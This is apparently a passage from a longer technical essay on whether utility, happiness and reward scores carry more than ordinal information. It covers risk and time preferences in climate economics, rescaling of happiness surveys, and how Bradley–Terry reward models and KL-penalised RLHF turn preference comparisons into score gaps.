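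Suppose an economist offers someone gambles over income and concludes that γ is 4. In a model of climate policy, that value implies that preventing $1 million of damage in a century is worth at most $363 today. It also implies that taking $256 from one person to give $1 to another can be justified. The economist never asked the person about either tradeoff. Another economist might start from views about redistribution, find that people would accept a loss of at most $4 to give someone else $1, and set γ at 1. Preventing the same future damage would then be worth about 380 times as much.

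In climate economics, the different meanings of γ can have opposite implications for policy. If γ measures aversion to inequality, a high value is a reason to spend less on future people, because most models assume they will be richer than we are. If it measures aversion to risk, a high value is a reason to spend more, as insurance against catastrophic warming. The Stern Review, a 2006 report for the British government, set γ at 1, while the economist William Nordhaus set it at 2 in the 2007 version of his DICE model. This was one source of their disagreement over how fast to cut emissions. They also disagreed about how much to discount future welfare merely because it comes later.

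A two-year example shows why even a complete record of saving without risk cannot reveal a person's attitude to risk. Suppose one person maximises the average value of ln c₁ + ln c₂ and another maximises the average value of c₁ · c₂, where c₁ and c₂ are consumption in each year in thousands of dollars. The product is an increasing transformation of the sum, so both formulas rank all sure plans in the same order and predict the same saving at every interest rate. Now offer each person either 75 in both years or an even chance of 50 in both years or 100 in both years. The first person prefers the sure plan, which scores 8.63 against an average of 8.52 for the gamble, while the second prefers the gamble, which averages 6,250 against 5,625 for the sure plan.

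Larry Epstein and Stanley Zin used this freedom in 1989 to give risk and time separate parameters, building on work by David Kreps and Evan Porteus. They define the value V of a consumption plan recursively, from this year's consumption c and the uncertain value V′ of the plan from next year onwards:

m = (average of V′^(1−γ))^(1/(1−γ))

V = [(1−β) · c^(1−ρ) + β · m^(1−ρ)]^(1/(1−ρ)).

The first equation uses only γ and replaces the uncertain future with m, the sure value that the person considers equally good. The second combines m with this year's consumption, with a weight β on the future, and uses ρ (rho) to express how much the person dislikes uneven consumption over time. Economists call 1/ρ the elasticity of intertemporal substitution, which is roughly the percentage by which a person raises later consumption relative to earlier consumption when later consumption becomes 1% cheaper.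 If ρ equals γ, preferences are the same as under the older model.

Suppose someone consumes 70 this year and has an even chance of consuming 50 or 100 next year, the final year. With γ at 4, the uncertain year is as good as a sure 60.6. If β is one half and ρ is 1, V is the geometric mean of 70 and 60.6, or 65.1. With γ at 1, the uncertain year is as good as a sure 70.7, and V rises to 70.4. Changing γ doesn't affect how the person would trade a sure amount this year for a sure amount next year.

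In a well-known 2004 model of share prices, Ravi Bansal and Amir Yaron set risk aversion at 10 and the elasticity of intertemporal substitution at 1.5. The single-parameter model does not allow this combination, because risk aversion of 10 would fix the elasticity at 0.1. They chose their values partly to fit market data, so the model does not establish that individuals have these attitudes.

Under Epstein–Zin preferences, a person whose γ is larger than ρ would rather learn early how much they will consume in future, even if they can do nothing with the information. Some economists find this implication awkward. The theory also describes a single consumer and has no parameter for inequality between people, so a climate economist who uses it still needs evidence or an ethical argument about distribution.

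### Averaging answers about happiness

The General Social Survey, which has run in the United States since 1972, asks people whether they are "very happy", "pretty happy" or "not too happy". Researchers often score these answers 0, 1 and 2 and average them, but some use an ordered probit model, which assumes that happiness follows a bell curve and that people pick an answer according to the range their happiness falls in. Either method gives an average for each group.

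Bond and Lang (2019), in *The sad truth about happiness scales*, argue that these averages almost never show which of two groups is happier. Even if everyone reports their happiness accurately and uses the words in the same way, the data only rank levels of happiness, so any increasing transformation of the scale fits them equally well. Two averages keep the same order under all these transformations only if one group always has at least as large a share of people above a given level of happiness as the other, whichever level we pick. Statisticians call this first-order stochastic dominance.

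An earlier draft, Bond and Lang (2016), gives an example with two groups. The last row below applies one of the draft's rescalings to its estimates.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Very happy | 20% | 28% |
| Pretty happy | 60% | 53% |
| Not too happy | 20% | 19% |
| Average happiness, assuming bell curves | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| Standard deviation | 0.59 | 0.68 |
| Average after replacing h with −e^(−2h) | −0.74 | −0.76 |

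In the bell-curve estimates, the boundary between "not too happy" and "pretty happy" is at 0, and the one between "pretty happy" and "very happy" is at 1. Group B has the higher average, but its happiness is more spread out. The distributions cross at the 13th percentile, and below that point people in group B are less happy than people at the same percentile in group A. Replacing each level of happiness h with −e^(−2h) keeps all levels in order but stretches the gaps at the bottom and compresses those at the top. Group B's unhappiest members then pull its average below group A's.

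If a bell curve has mean μ and standard deviation σ, the average of −e^(−ch) is

−exp(−cμ + ½c²σ²).

A wider spread lowers this average, and raising c increases the effect. With the table's figures, the order reverses once c passes about 1.75. Bond and Lang compare such rescalings with the distribution of income in the United States. In these two groups, a c of about 2 would make happiness roughly as skewed as income, so the reversal doesn't require an outlandish distribution. Some rescaling will always reverse the order when two groups' bell curves have different spreads, and estimates of the spreads will almost never be exactly equal.

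In an appendix, Bond and Lang (2018) rescaled nine findings from published research and reversed all of them. One was the Easterlin paradox, that Americans did not become happier as their country grew richer. If happiness follows a bell curve, average happiness falls slightly as national income rises. If happiness is skewed to the left, as in the example above, the relation disappears at c = 0.68. It becomes positive and statistically significant at the 5% level only at c = 2.25, which makes happiness slightly more skewed than income. The other findings included the U-shaped relation between happiness and age, the decline in women's happiness, and the effects of marriage, children and disability.

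The estimated trade-off between unemployment and inflation depended more on the assumed shape of the happiness distribution. In 2001 Rafael Di Tella, Robert MacCulloch and Andrew Oswald estimated from European surveys that a percentage point of unemployment lowers happiness 1.7 times as much as a percentage point of inflation. Bond and Lang got 1.73 with bell curves and slightly later data. A mild right skew lowered the ratio to exactly 1, and an equal left skew raised it to 2.06. With a right skew like that of incomes, more unemployment went with higher average happiness, though the estimate was too imprecise to distinguish from no effect. Country rankings changed even more. Nigeria ranked fifth of 59 countries with bell curves, first with a strong right skew and last with a strong left skew.

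Skewing happiness to the left gives more weight to changes among the least happy people, whom unemployment probably hurts most. A reader who thinks 2.06 is a better estimate than 1 may therefore be making a moral judgment about whose happiness matters more.

Economists could give the gaps a meaning by tying happiness to an outcome such as suicide risk. Bond and Lang object that the conclusions may then depend on the outcome chosen, and they see no reason not to study the outcome directly. For instance, they find strong evidence that Moving to Opportunity, an American programme that helped poor families move to better neighbourhoods, reduced symptoms of depression, whatever one thinks of its effect on average happiness.

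### How far must the scale bend?

A transformation that reverses a result may exist but be implausible. Kaiser and Vendrik (2021), in *How threatening are transformations of happiness scales to subjective wellbeing research?*, argue that people treat the steps between answers on a response scale as roughly equal. In German survey data, they found that reversing the sign of a result was impossible or implausible for many demographic variables.

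Kaiser and Vendrik also devised a simple test for results that no relabelling of the answers can reverse. It compares the share of each group above every cut between adjacent answers. In the table above, 81% of group B and 80% of group A are at least "pretty happy", and 28% of group B and 20% of group A are "very happy". Group B is ahead at both cuts, so its average is higher whatever increasing numbers we assign to the three answers. Bond and Lang's reversal works only because it also changes how happy people are assumed to be within each answer.

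Other comparisons depend on the scores assigned to the answers. Suppose everyone in one group is "pretty happy", while 55% of another group are "very happy" and 45% are "not too happy". If "not too happy", "pretty happy" and "very happy" score 0, 1 and 2, the second group has the higher average, 1.1 to 1. If "pretty happy" scores 1.2 instead, the first group has the higher average, 1.2 to 1.1.

In *Measuring the Unmeasurable?*, Kaiser and Lepinteur (2026) propose a way to measure the size of that change. They divide the standard deviation of the gaps between adjacent scores by its largest possible value. The result is 0 when the gaps are equal and 1 when a single step covers the whole scale. Scoring the three answers 0, 1.2 and 2 makes the lower step 60% of the scale and the upper step 40%, which gives 0.2.

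Kaiser and Lepinteur then ran experiments to find out how people use such scales. Many people treated the steps as equal or nearly equal, and extreme departures were rare. They used this evidence to judge which rescalings are plausible, and re-estimated more than 28,000 coefficients from 73 papers on wellbeing in leading economics journals. About 25% changed sign under some plausible rescaling, and about 60% did so when any rescaling that kept the answers in order was allowed. The remaining 40% or so pass the invariance test with respect to the scores assigned to the answers.

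The 25% counts every result that at least one plausible rescaling could overturn, so it does not estimate how many published results are wrong. Precisely estimated results held up best. Of those significant at the 0.1% level, roughly 95% remained significant at the 5% level under every relabelling. The ratios between effects were much less stable. The increase in income needed to offset unemployment varied substantially even when the scale was only slightly nonlinear.

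This is good evidence against treating all increasing transformations as equally likely. It doesn't fully answer Bond and Lang, because relabelling doesn't show how happiness varies among people who give the same answer. Kaiser and Lepinteur tested whether this variation matters by asking about life satisfaction on both a continuous scale and one with separate answer options. The estimated effects were almost identical, so they consider the problem minor. But people may also use a continuous scale unevenly, and the comparison could not detect that.

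### Medians and response times

Another response is to compare medians instead of averages. Chen, Oparina, Powdthavee and colleagues (2022) propose this in *Robust Ranking of Happiness Outcomes*, because an increasing transformation cannot change which of two medians is higher. In Bond and Lang's example, the bell curves have medians of 0.50 for group A and 0.60 for group B, so group B stays ahead under every such transformation.

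The survey answers alone would not establish this result, because the median person in both groups answered "pretty happy". Ranking the two medians within that answer requires an assumption about how happiness is distributed. Comparing medians is also different from comparing averages. A policy that made the unhappiest fifth of a population much happier, but still less happy than the median person, would raise the average and leave the median unchanged.

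Liu and Netzer (2023), in *Happy Times*, use response times as evidence of how happiness differs among people who give the same answer. Someone who is very happy can say "happy" at once, while someone near the boundary between "happy" and "unhappy" will hesitate. To test this, they surveyed about 8,000 people online and followed each question with a second one that asked for a more precise answer. People who then gave the more extreme answer, such as "very happy" rather than "moderately happy", had answered the first question faster on average. Of 28 such comparisons, 25 were statistically significant at the 1% level.

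Suppose a survey offers only the answers "happy" and "unhappy". Without response times, we can be sure that group A is happier than group B only if everyone in A answers "happy" and everyone in B answers "unhappy". If we also know response times, it is enough that at every moment, at least as many people in A as in B have answered "happy" and no more people in A than in B have answered "unhappy". Group A is then ahead at every level of happiness, so its average is higher on any scale.

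If group A meets only part of this condition, Liu and Netzer can sometimes still rank the averages by letting fast "happy" answers offset fast "unhappy" ones. To do this, they must assume that equally fast answers on either side of the boundary are equally far from it. Some of the information about gaps therefore comes from this assumed link between speed and distance rather than from the answers.

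Response times supported a ranking of averages in every comparison between social groups for attitudes to risk and for satisfaction with work and social life. For overall happiness they did so in only some comparisons, and for patience they often did not. When the survey offered three answers instead of two, the method could not rank any groups, because a quick "neither happy nor unhappy" does not show which of the other two answers a person was closer to giving.

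### Assumptions between a ranking and a scale

In *Cardinality versus Ordinality: A Suggested Compromise* (2006), Michael Mandler argued that economists don't have to choose between knowing only the order of utilities and knowing the relative sizes of all the gaps between them. He described a person by a set of utility functions instead of just one. Ordinal utility allows the largest set, cardinal utility allows a much smaller one, and many useful assumptions allow a set between the two in size.

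His main example is concavity, the assumption that marginal utility diminishes. The square root of income, the logarithm of income and −1 divided by income are all concave, and none is a positive linear transformation of another. An analyst who assumes only concavity can use any of them, but not the square of income, which is not concave even though it ranks incomes in the same order.

Suppose two people have incomes of $100,000 and $16,000, and the same concave function describes how much utility each gets from income. Moving $36,000 from the richer person to the poorer leaves them with $64,000 and $52,000. Every such function gives a higher total after the transfer, because each dollar is worth more to the person who has less. Mandler showed that diminishing marginal utility is enough to support the utilitarian case for such redistribution, without full cardinality. The case still requires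 utility to be comparable between people.

Knowing that utility is concave doesn't tell an analyst how much waste a transfer can involve before it lowers total utility. If only $9,000 of the $36,000 arrives, the incomes become $64,000 and $25,000. Total utility falls if utility is the square root of income, stays the same if it is the logarithm, and rises if it is −1 divided by income. These are the constant-relative-risk-aversion functions with γ equal to 0.5, 1 and 2. To judge this transfer, an analyst therefore has to know whether γ is above or below 1, but not its exact value.

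A ranking of incomes does not imply concavity, so concavity needs separate evidence. Benkert, Liu and Netzer (2024) note in *Time is Knowledge* that economists commonly accept that marginal happiness declines with income, although nobody had established this empirically. They set out to test it with response times.

Whether mixing misled economists depended on where the gaps in utility came from. The household's demand for food and its $18.03 of compensation use no such gaps. The $363 estimate of future damage uses gaps that were measured with gambles and then assumed to hold for differences between generations. For happiness, the experiments on how people use scales put bounds on the gaps. The bounds are often tight enough to show whether unemployment makes people less happy, but too loose to show how much extra income would make up for it.

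## How a reward model turns comparisons into scores

Developers usually build a reward model by replacing the last layer of a language model, which predicts the next word, with one that outputs a single number. For each comparison, the reward model gives each response a separate score based on the prompt and that response. The label records only which response the person preferred, so it doesn't include a target value for either score.

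The Bradley–Terry formula turns the two scores into a prediction of the label. If d is the score of response A minus the score of response B, then

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−d)).

If responses A and B have equal scores, the model predicts that people will choose each one half the time. If A's score is higher by 1, the model predicts that people will choose A about 73% of the time. That rises to about 88% for a gap of 2 and about 98% for a gap of 4.

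Developers measure how far the prediction missed by taking the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the actual label. If the preferred response leads by d, this loss is

loss = ln(1 + e^(−d)).

When A's score is ahead by 2, the loss is 0.13 if the person chose A and 2.13 if they chose B. Training adjusts the network to lower the average loss over all the labels. Each label pushes on the gap between the scores in proportion to the probability the model gave the opposite label. Here, a label for B pushes about seven times as hard as a label for A.

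Suppose 100 people compare the same two responses and 88 choose A. The average loss is 0.43 at a gap of 1, 0.37 at a gap of 2 and 0.41 at a gap of 3. Widening the gap improves the fit to the 88 votes for A and worsens the fit to the 12 votes for B, and the two effects balance at

d = ln(88/12) ≈ 1.99.

None of the 100 people said how much better A was. The size of the gap comes entirely from how their votes split.

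### Why a split vote becomes a distance

The formula assumes that choices vary because people perceive scores with random error. In *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026) describe a person who picks the response whose true score plus error is larger. If the errors are independent and follow a Gumbel distribution (a bell-like curve with a longer tail on one side), the choices follow the formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If the errors follow a normal bell curve, the choices follow Thurstone's 1927 model.

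*Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) derives the same formula from differences between annotators, the people who supply the labels. Under this interpretation, each annotator may be perfectly consistent, and an 88% vote for A means that 88% of them prefer A.

The Bradley–Terry and Thurstone curves give nearly the same score gaps for close votes but different gaps for lopsided ones. The table sets the gap for a 75% vote at 1 under both curves.

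| Share choosing the preferred response | Gap under Bradley–Terry | Gap under Thurstone |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.37 | 0.38 |
| 75% | 1 | 1 |
| 90% | 2.0 | 1.9 |
| 99% | 4.2 | 3.4 |
| 99.9% | 6.3 | 4.6 |

The assumed shape of the noise can determine which of two language models gets the higher average score, even when the votes are the same. In one example, 99.9% of people prefer model X's response on the first of four prompts, and 90% prefer model Y's on each of the other three. Under Bradley–Terry, X's lead of 6.3 on the first prompt is larger than Y's combined lead of 6.0 on the others, so X has the higher average. Under Thurstone, X's lead is 4.6 and Y's combined lead is 5.7, so Y has the higher average.

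In principle, votes can reveal the shape of the curve that relates score gaps to choice frequencies. Gérard Debreu proved in 1958 that choice frequencies yield a cardinal scale if the options are rich enough and the frequencies satisfy a condition much like the one Luce and Suppes give for judgements about gaps. The requirement that gaps add up determines the curve, so Debreu did not have to assume one. In practice, Bradley–Terry and Thurstone make similar predictions. If 73.1% of people prefer A to B and 73.1% prefer B to C, Bradley–Terry predicts that 88.1% will prefer A to C, and Thurstone predicts 89.1%. Distinguishing the two would take thousands of votes on the same three responses.

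The gaps may also fail to add up under any curve, as with Savage's pony and bicycles. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) describes cycles, in which people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A because a different quality dominates each comparison. No set of scores can reproduce a cycle. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) examines when Bradley–Terry scores can represent a set of comparisons. They can do so only if the odds multiply, so that odds of 3 to 1 for A over B and 2 to 1 for B over C imply odds of 6 to 1 for A over C.

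*Beyond Ordinal Preferences* offers evidence against the logistic shape. Annotators stated how much they would pay to replace one response with another, and the amounts clustered more tightly around the centre than a logistic distribution would, with thinner tails. This evidence is weaker than it seems because the amounts come from thousands of different pairs, so their distribution also depends on how much the pairs differ in quality. Bradley–Terry restricts only the noise in judgements of a given pair.

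### What the labels leave open

The formula uses only the difference between two scores for the same prompt, so adding a constant to every score for that prompt changes none of the predictions. The constant can differ between prompts. If two essays score 3 and 1 and two answers to a medical question score 0 and −2, adding 10 to both medical scores fits the labels equally well. The labels therefore do not show whether the better essay is a better response than the better medical answer. Zeng and colleagues note that the data determine a unique set of scores only if the score of some reference response is already known. A trained network outputs a definite number for each response, but the constants in those numbers are by-products of its starting weights and training.

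The constants cancel when developers compare two models on the same prompts, because each constant shifts both averages by the same amount. But they do affect which responses pass a fixed cut-off, such as when a developer discards every response that scores below zero. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) makes this criticism of Bradley–Terry scores. It adds labels that rate individual responses as "good", "normal" or "bad", which tie the scores to an absolute standard.

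Comparisons between responses to different prompts would also link the constants. Sun and colleagues see no theoretical reason to avoid such comparisons. They show that, under certain assumptions, mixing prompts would raise the share of correct labels, because the responses would differ more in quality on average and be easier to tell apart. But annotators would need to know which standard to use. They could rank a fine poem against a mediocre answer about drug doses by how well each fulfills its prompt or by how much each matters to the person who asked, and the two rankings could differ.

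As on Thurstone's scale, the unit of the scores is the amount of noise in the choices. If careful annotators choose A over B 88% of the time and hurried ones choose it 73% of the time, the two scores will be 2 apart in a model fitted to the first group's choices and 1 apart in a model fitted to the second's. Likewise, if annotators are more reliable about code than about poetry, a given improvement in quality produces a larger gap in scores for code.

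### Unanimous votes and single votes

In the example with 100 voters, the best-fitting gap was finite because 12 people chose B. If all 100 choose A, the loss is 0.13 at a gap of 2, 0.007 at a gap of 5 and 0.00005 at a gap of 10. The loss keeps falling as the gap widens, so the best-fitting gap is infinite. In 2023, Mohammad Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues identified this as a cause of overfitting in methods that train a language model directly on comparisons.

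Most training sets for reward models contain only one label for each pair of responses. Even if 80% of people would choose A over B, that label shows only a win or a loss. Sun and colleagues contrast these training sets with Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from competing language models. Chatbot Arena had collected more than 1.7 million comparisons of 130 models, an average of over 26,000 per model, whereas a reward model's training set typically compares each response once.

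The reward model can estimate frequencies only by pooling similar pairs. Suppose 1,000 pairs differ mainly in that one response cites a source, and annotators chose that response in 700 of them. A network that pools these pairs will assign the citation a score gap of ln(700/300), or about 0.85. Sun and colleagues prove that the estimated gaps approach the true ones as the data grow, if the noise follows the Bradley–Terry model and the true scores vary smoothly with the features the network receives. With limited data, the estimates depend on which pairs the network pools. If a citation is decorative in one response and essential in another, a network that doesn't distinguish the two cases will assign both citations the same gap of 0.85.

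The same error in an estimated frequency changes the score gap more when votes are lopsided. Raising the estimate from 50% to 51% adds 0.04 to the gap, while raising it from 98% to 99% adds 0.70. The largest gaps are therefore the hardest to estimate, and they also have the most influence on an average.

A network flexible enough to fit every label can also reduce its loss by multiplying all its scores by ten, which leaves their order unchanged. The size of the gaps between scores then depends partly on when developers stop training and whether they penalise large values.

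### Consistent choices and important ones

Even if we knew the exact frequency of each choice, the scores may not reflect how much an improvement matters. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* compares two improvements to a response. One removes an obvious spelling mistake, and the other replaces dangerous medical advice with accurate information. Almost everyone prefers the improved version in both cases, so a Bradley–Terry model assigns about the same score gap to both.

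A reward model could give a spelling mistake a larger score gap than a medical error. Suppose 99% of annotators choose the version without the typo, but only 95% choose the version without the medical error, because recognising it takes some expertise. The score gap would be 4.6 for the typo and 2.9 for the medical error. Collecting more labels would make these figures more precise, but would not change which is larger.

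Choice frequencies carry some information about the size of the difference in quality. Responses close in quality are hard to tell apart, and Sun and colleagues draw on psychological research to assume that annotators make fewer mistakes as the true gap grows. This assumption is reasonable for two summaries of the same article that differ slightly in clarity, but much less so when one difference is trivial but obvious and the other is serious but hard to see.

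### What unlimited data would determine

In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022), Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues work out what different kinds of comparison would reveal given unlimited data. They consider a system that earns a reward at each step. A person compares whole sequences of steps by their total reward, with later rewards counting for less.

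| Data | What they determine about the total rewards |
|---|---|
| Error-free comparisons of sequences | Their order, and in some settings more |
| Comparisons with Bradley–Terry noise | Their sizes, up to an added constant |
| Error-free preferences between lotteries over sequences | Their sizes, up to a positive linear transformation |

Noisy comparisons can reveal more than error-free ones. A person who never makes mistakes chooses the better sequence every time, whether it is slightly better or far better. With Bradley–Terry noise, the person makes fewer mistakes when the gap in quality is larger, so the rate of mistakes reveals the size of the gap. Skalse and colleagues stress that many other kinds of noise would not reveal it. If annotators pressed the wrong button 10% of the time however large the gap was, the data would reveal only which sequence was better.

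Error-free comparisons between sequences can sometimes reveal more than an order, because a sequence may contain several rewards that add up. Ignoring the discount on later rewards, someone who prefers a sequence with one large reward to a sequence with two equal small ones values the large reward at more than twice a small one. A label that compares two complete responses to a prompt does not compare sums of rewards, so it does not provide this extra information.

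The lottery result is von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem applied to sequences. It needs no assumption about noise because the probabilities in the lotteries provide the scale. Ordinary preference datasets, however, do not contain choices between lotteries. The noisy comparisons in the table leave only one constant undetermined because people can compare sequences with different starting points. If people only compare responses to the same prompt, each prompt has its own undetermined constant.

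These results assume that the person's choices follow the stated model. If the noise in those choices has some other shape, the estimated gaps will be precise with unlimited data but still wrong.

### The case for needing only the order

Sun and colleagues argue that much of this uncertainty may not matter. Developers use a reward model to identify good responses, and any increasing transformation of the true scores ranks responses in the same order. If a system generates 16 responses to a prompt and returns the one with the highest score, doubling some gaps between scores and halving others doesn't change which response it returns, as long as the order stays the same.

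They therefore propose aiming for order consistency, which means that the learned scores rank any two responses in the same order as the true scores. They prove that a model that agrees with nearly all the noisy labels will usually also agree with the true order, most reliably where the true scores differ enough that annotators rarely make mistakes. Bradley–Terry is one way to reach this goal. Another is to train an ordinary classifier to predict from a single response whether it won its comparison, and use the classifier's log-odds as the score. After more than 12,000 training runs with six language models and two datasets, they concluded that the classifier is an effective alternative to Bradley–Terry.

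The argument is sound for choosing among responses to a single prompt. Sun and colleagues make it for methods that pick from a sample of responses and for contextual bandits, where a system chooses one action in each situation. The argument does not extend to averages over prompts, because an increasing transformation of the scores can change which of two language models has the higher average score. Whether this matters in training depends on how the training method uses the scores.

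Order consistency covers pairs of responses to different prompts, but labels that compare responses to the same prompt provide no direct evidence about those pairs.

### Labels that record how much better

Many annotators also grade how much better the preferred response is, marking it "slightly better", "better" or "much better" on a scale that often has seven or eight points. Nathan Lambert says in *Lecture 8* of his RLHF course that almost everyone reduces these grades to "chosen" and "rejected" before training. Some developers instead assign numbers to the grades by hand. Meta's Llama 2 team tried adding 3, 2, 1 and 0 to the required score gap for its four grades, from strongest to weakest, although the grades don't show that the steps between them are equal.

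*Beyond Binary Preferences* (Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) uses ordinal regression instead. This method divides the possible score gaps into intervals, one for each grade, and learns the boundaries from the data along with the scores. Suppose "slightly better" covers gaps from 0.5 to 1.5, "better" covers 1.5 to 3, and "much better" covers anything larger. With logistic noise, a gap of 2 then gives a 27% chance of "much better", a 35% chance of "better" and a 20% chance of "slightly better". The remaining 18% covers ties and preferences for the other response.

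This method requires only that the grades be ordered. It also lets annotators mark removing a typo as "slightly better" and removing a medical error as "much better". The sizes of the fitted gaps still depend on the assumed noise and on whether annotators use the grades the same way across prompts.

Afsharrad and colleagues compared ordinal regression with a Bradley–Terry model that ignored the grades. They trained both on HelpSteer2, a set of graded comparisons, and tested them on RewardBench, a benchmark of response pairs in which one response is known to be better. A model makes an error when it scores the worse response higher, and the margin of the error is the difference between the two scores.

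| Errors on RewardBench | Plain Bradley–Terry | Ordinal regression |
|---|---|---|
| Number of pairs ranked wrongly | 433 | 282 |
| Average margin of those errors | 3.827 | 0.501 |
| Largest margin (approximate) | 20 | 2.5 |

The number of errors depends only on the order of the scores, so it passes the invariance test. Methods that use the grades make fewer errors, but ordinal regression is not clearly better than simpler ways of using them. The best version of ordinal regression had a higher average than all three simpler methods in seven of 12 combinations of language model, training set and benchmark.

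The margins are harder to interpret because they are raw differences between scores, and the two models may score on different scales. If we divide all the plain model's scores by 7.64, it still makes the same 433 errors, but their average margin falls to 0.501 and the largest to about 2.6. The reported 87% reduction in the severity of errors could therefore be largely a difference in scale. The training procedure gives some reason to suspect this, because Afsharrad and colleagues penalise large boundaries between grades, which also keeps the scores small. They show that both can grow without limit without the penalty. The plain model has no boundaries, so the penalty does not keep its scores small.

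The comparison is defensible if the scores are read as probabilities, since both models assume the same amount of logistic noise. With a gap of 3.8, the plain model predicts that 98% of people will prefer the higher-scoring response. A gap of 20 corresponds to all but about one person in 500 million. A model that is wrong at those margins is badly overconfident, but shrinking its scores would make it less confident without any graded labels. A fairer measure of severity would divide each error's margin by the model's typical gap on pairs it ranks correctly.

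A separate test gives better evidence that the model learned something about the size of preferences from the grades. On 448 pairs kept out of training, ordinal regression predicted the exact grade, out of seven, 29.7% of the time and came within one grade 72.5% of the time. The best figures for the simpler methods, with boundaries fitted after training, were 16.1% and 48.7%. Because the test compares grades rather than raw scores, small scores don't improve a model's result.

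Afsharrad and colleagues also moved every training label up or down by one grade at random. This barely changed the model's accuracy on RewardBench or its ability to predict the original grades, presumably because errors in opposite directions tend to cancel across similar pairs. Errors would not cancel if annotators used "much better" more freely for spelling than for medicine, because the errors for each kind of prompt would all run in the same direction.

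## Which training methods use the order and which use the sizes

A reward model can rank every response to a prompt correctly and still put the wrong gaps between their scores. Whether the gaps matter depends on how developers use the scores. A method uses only the order of the scores for a prompt if it produces the same result under every increasing transformation of them.

### Keeping the best of several responses

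Best-of-n sampling returns the highest-scoring of n responses to a prompt, so it uses only the order of the scores. Benchmarks for reward models usually report accuracy, the share of response pairs that a model ranks correctly. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves that a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal for best-of-n sampling.

The gaps between scores also don't affect how strongly the method favours good responses. If no two responses have equal scores, the system returns one from the better half of the model's output unless all n samples come from the worse half. With n = 4, it returns one from the better half 94% of the time.

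Researchers use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence to measure how far such a procedure departs from the original model. They take the logarithm of how many times likelier the procedure makes each response, then average it over the responses the procedure returns. A common formula gives the divergence as ln n − (n − 1)/n, which is 1.84 for n = 16. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) shows that this can be far too high for a model with few distinct responses. If the model has only two, equally likely at the start, the true divergence never exceeds ln 2, or about 0.69, while the formula grows without limit as n increases. Neither the formula nor the ln 2 limit depends on the scores.

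### Training with a KL penalty

RLHF changes the language model itself. Developers usually train it to maximise

average score − γ × KL divergence from the starting model.

The positive number γ sets the price of moving away from the starting model, and is unrelated to the γ that economists use for risk aversion. For each prompt, the ideal solution is

new probability = starting probability × e^(score/γ) / Z,

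where Z is whatever number makes the probabilities sum to 1.

*On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) gives a short derivation. Adding a little probability to a response changes the objective at a rate of

score − γ · (ln(new probability / starting probability) + 1).

At the optimum, this rate is the same for every response. Otherwise, shifting probability from a response with a low rate to one with a high rate would improve the result. The logarithm of the ratio of new to starting probability therefore equals score/γ plus a constant, and taking exponentials gives the solution. In practice, training only approaches this solution. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) approximates it without training, by drawing 8,192 responses to each prompt and reweighting them by the exponential of their scores.

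Adding a constant to every score for a prompt does not change the trained model, because Z cancels the constant, but changing the gaps between scores does. Suppose the starting model gives two responses equally often and γ is 1. The trained model then gives the better response 73% of the time if the score gap is 1, and 98% of the time if it is 4. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the same percentages of people would choose that response. So if 88% of people choose a response, the trained model gives it 88% of the time. With γ at 0.5, that rises to 98%.

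Developers normally use one value of γ for all prompts, so the model changes most on prompts with large gaps. In the two-response example, the KL divergence is 0.11 for a gap of 1 and 0.60 for a gap of 4. *Universal Bounds for Self-Normalized Kullback-Leibler Estimation* (2026) proves that, in general, as the penalty weakens, the divergence grows at a rate proportional to the variance of the scores of the trained model's responses. If annotators agree more about code than about poetry, the model's code will change more than its poetry, even if improvements to both matter equally.

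The gaps matter less when the penalty is weak. *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* (2025) studies scores based on a response's quantile q, the share of the starting model's responses that score no higher. It proves that the solutions for a family of transformations of q converge as the penalty's weight, γ, approaches zero. For example, q and ln q rank responses the same way and rise at the same rate near the top. With γ at 1, training on q gives responses an average quantile of 0.58, and training on ln q gives 0.67. With γ at 0.01, both give 0.99. In the limit, the model gives only its top-scored response, so the order alone determines the result.

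If scores never tie, best-of-n sampling produces exactly the KL-penalised solution for ln q with γ = 1/(n − 1). A method can therefore ignore the gaps between scores and still behave as if it used other gaps. In best-of-n sampling, those other gaps come from how often the starting model produces responses of each rank.

### Ten times as likely, or 1% more likely

Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, show how much the choice of gaps can matter. If people prefer one response to a reference response 99% of the time and another 99.9% of the time, the responses' Bradley–Terry scores are 4.60 and 6.91 above the reference's. With γ at 1, that gap of 2.31 means training multiplies the second response's probability relative to the first's by about ten, even though only nine more people in 1,000 prefer the second to the reference.

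Wang and colleagues replace each score r with

u = ln σ(r − r_ref).

Here r_ref is the reference's score for the same prompt, and σ is the Bradley–Terry formula. Since σ(r − r_ref) is the predicted share of people who prefer the response to the reference, the new scores are ln 0.99 and ln 0.999. They keep the same ranking but differ by only 0.009, which raises the better response's relative probability by a factor of 1.01. With γ at 0.1, the factor is about 11 billion for the original scores and 1.09 for the new ones.

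The transformation follows from a definition of what training is for. Wang and colleagues suppose that each response is either "good" or not, and that the trained model should produce the starting model's responses conditional on their being good. By Bayes' rule, each response's new probability is then proportional to

starting probability × P(good).

Raising P(good) to the power 1/γ controls how strongly training favours good responses. This matches the KL-penalised solution only if e^(u/γ) equals P(good)^(1/γ) up to a constant factor, so u must equal ln P(good) up to an added constant. If "good" means that a person would prefer the response to the reference, Bradley–Terry gives P(good) = σ(r − r_ref), so u can be set to ln σ(r − r_ref).

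The new scores rise more when a bad response improves than when a good one does. Moving a response from 4 points below the reference to level with it adds 3.3 to u, while moving it up another 4 points adds only 0.7. Subtracting r_ref removes each prompt's arbitrary constant, which would otherwise affect the result of a curved transformation.

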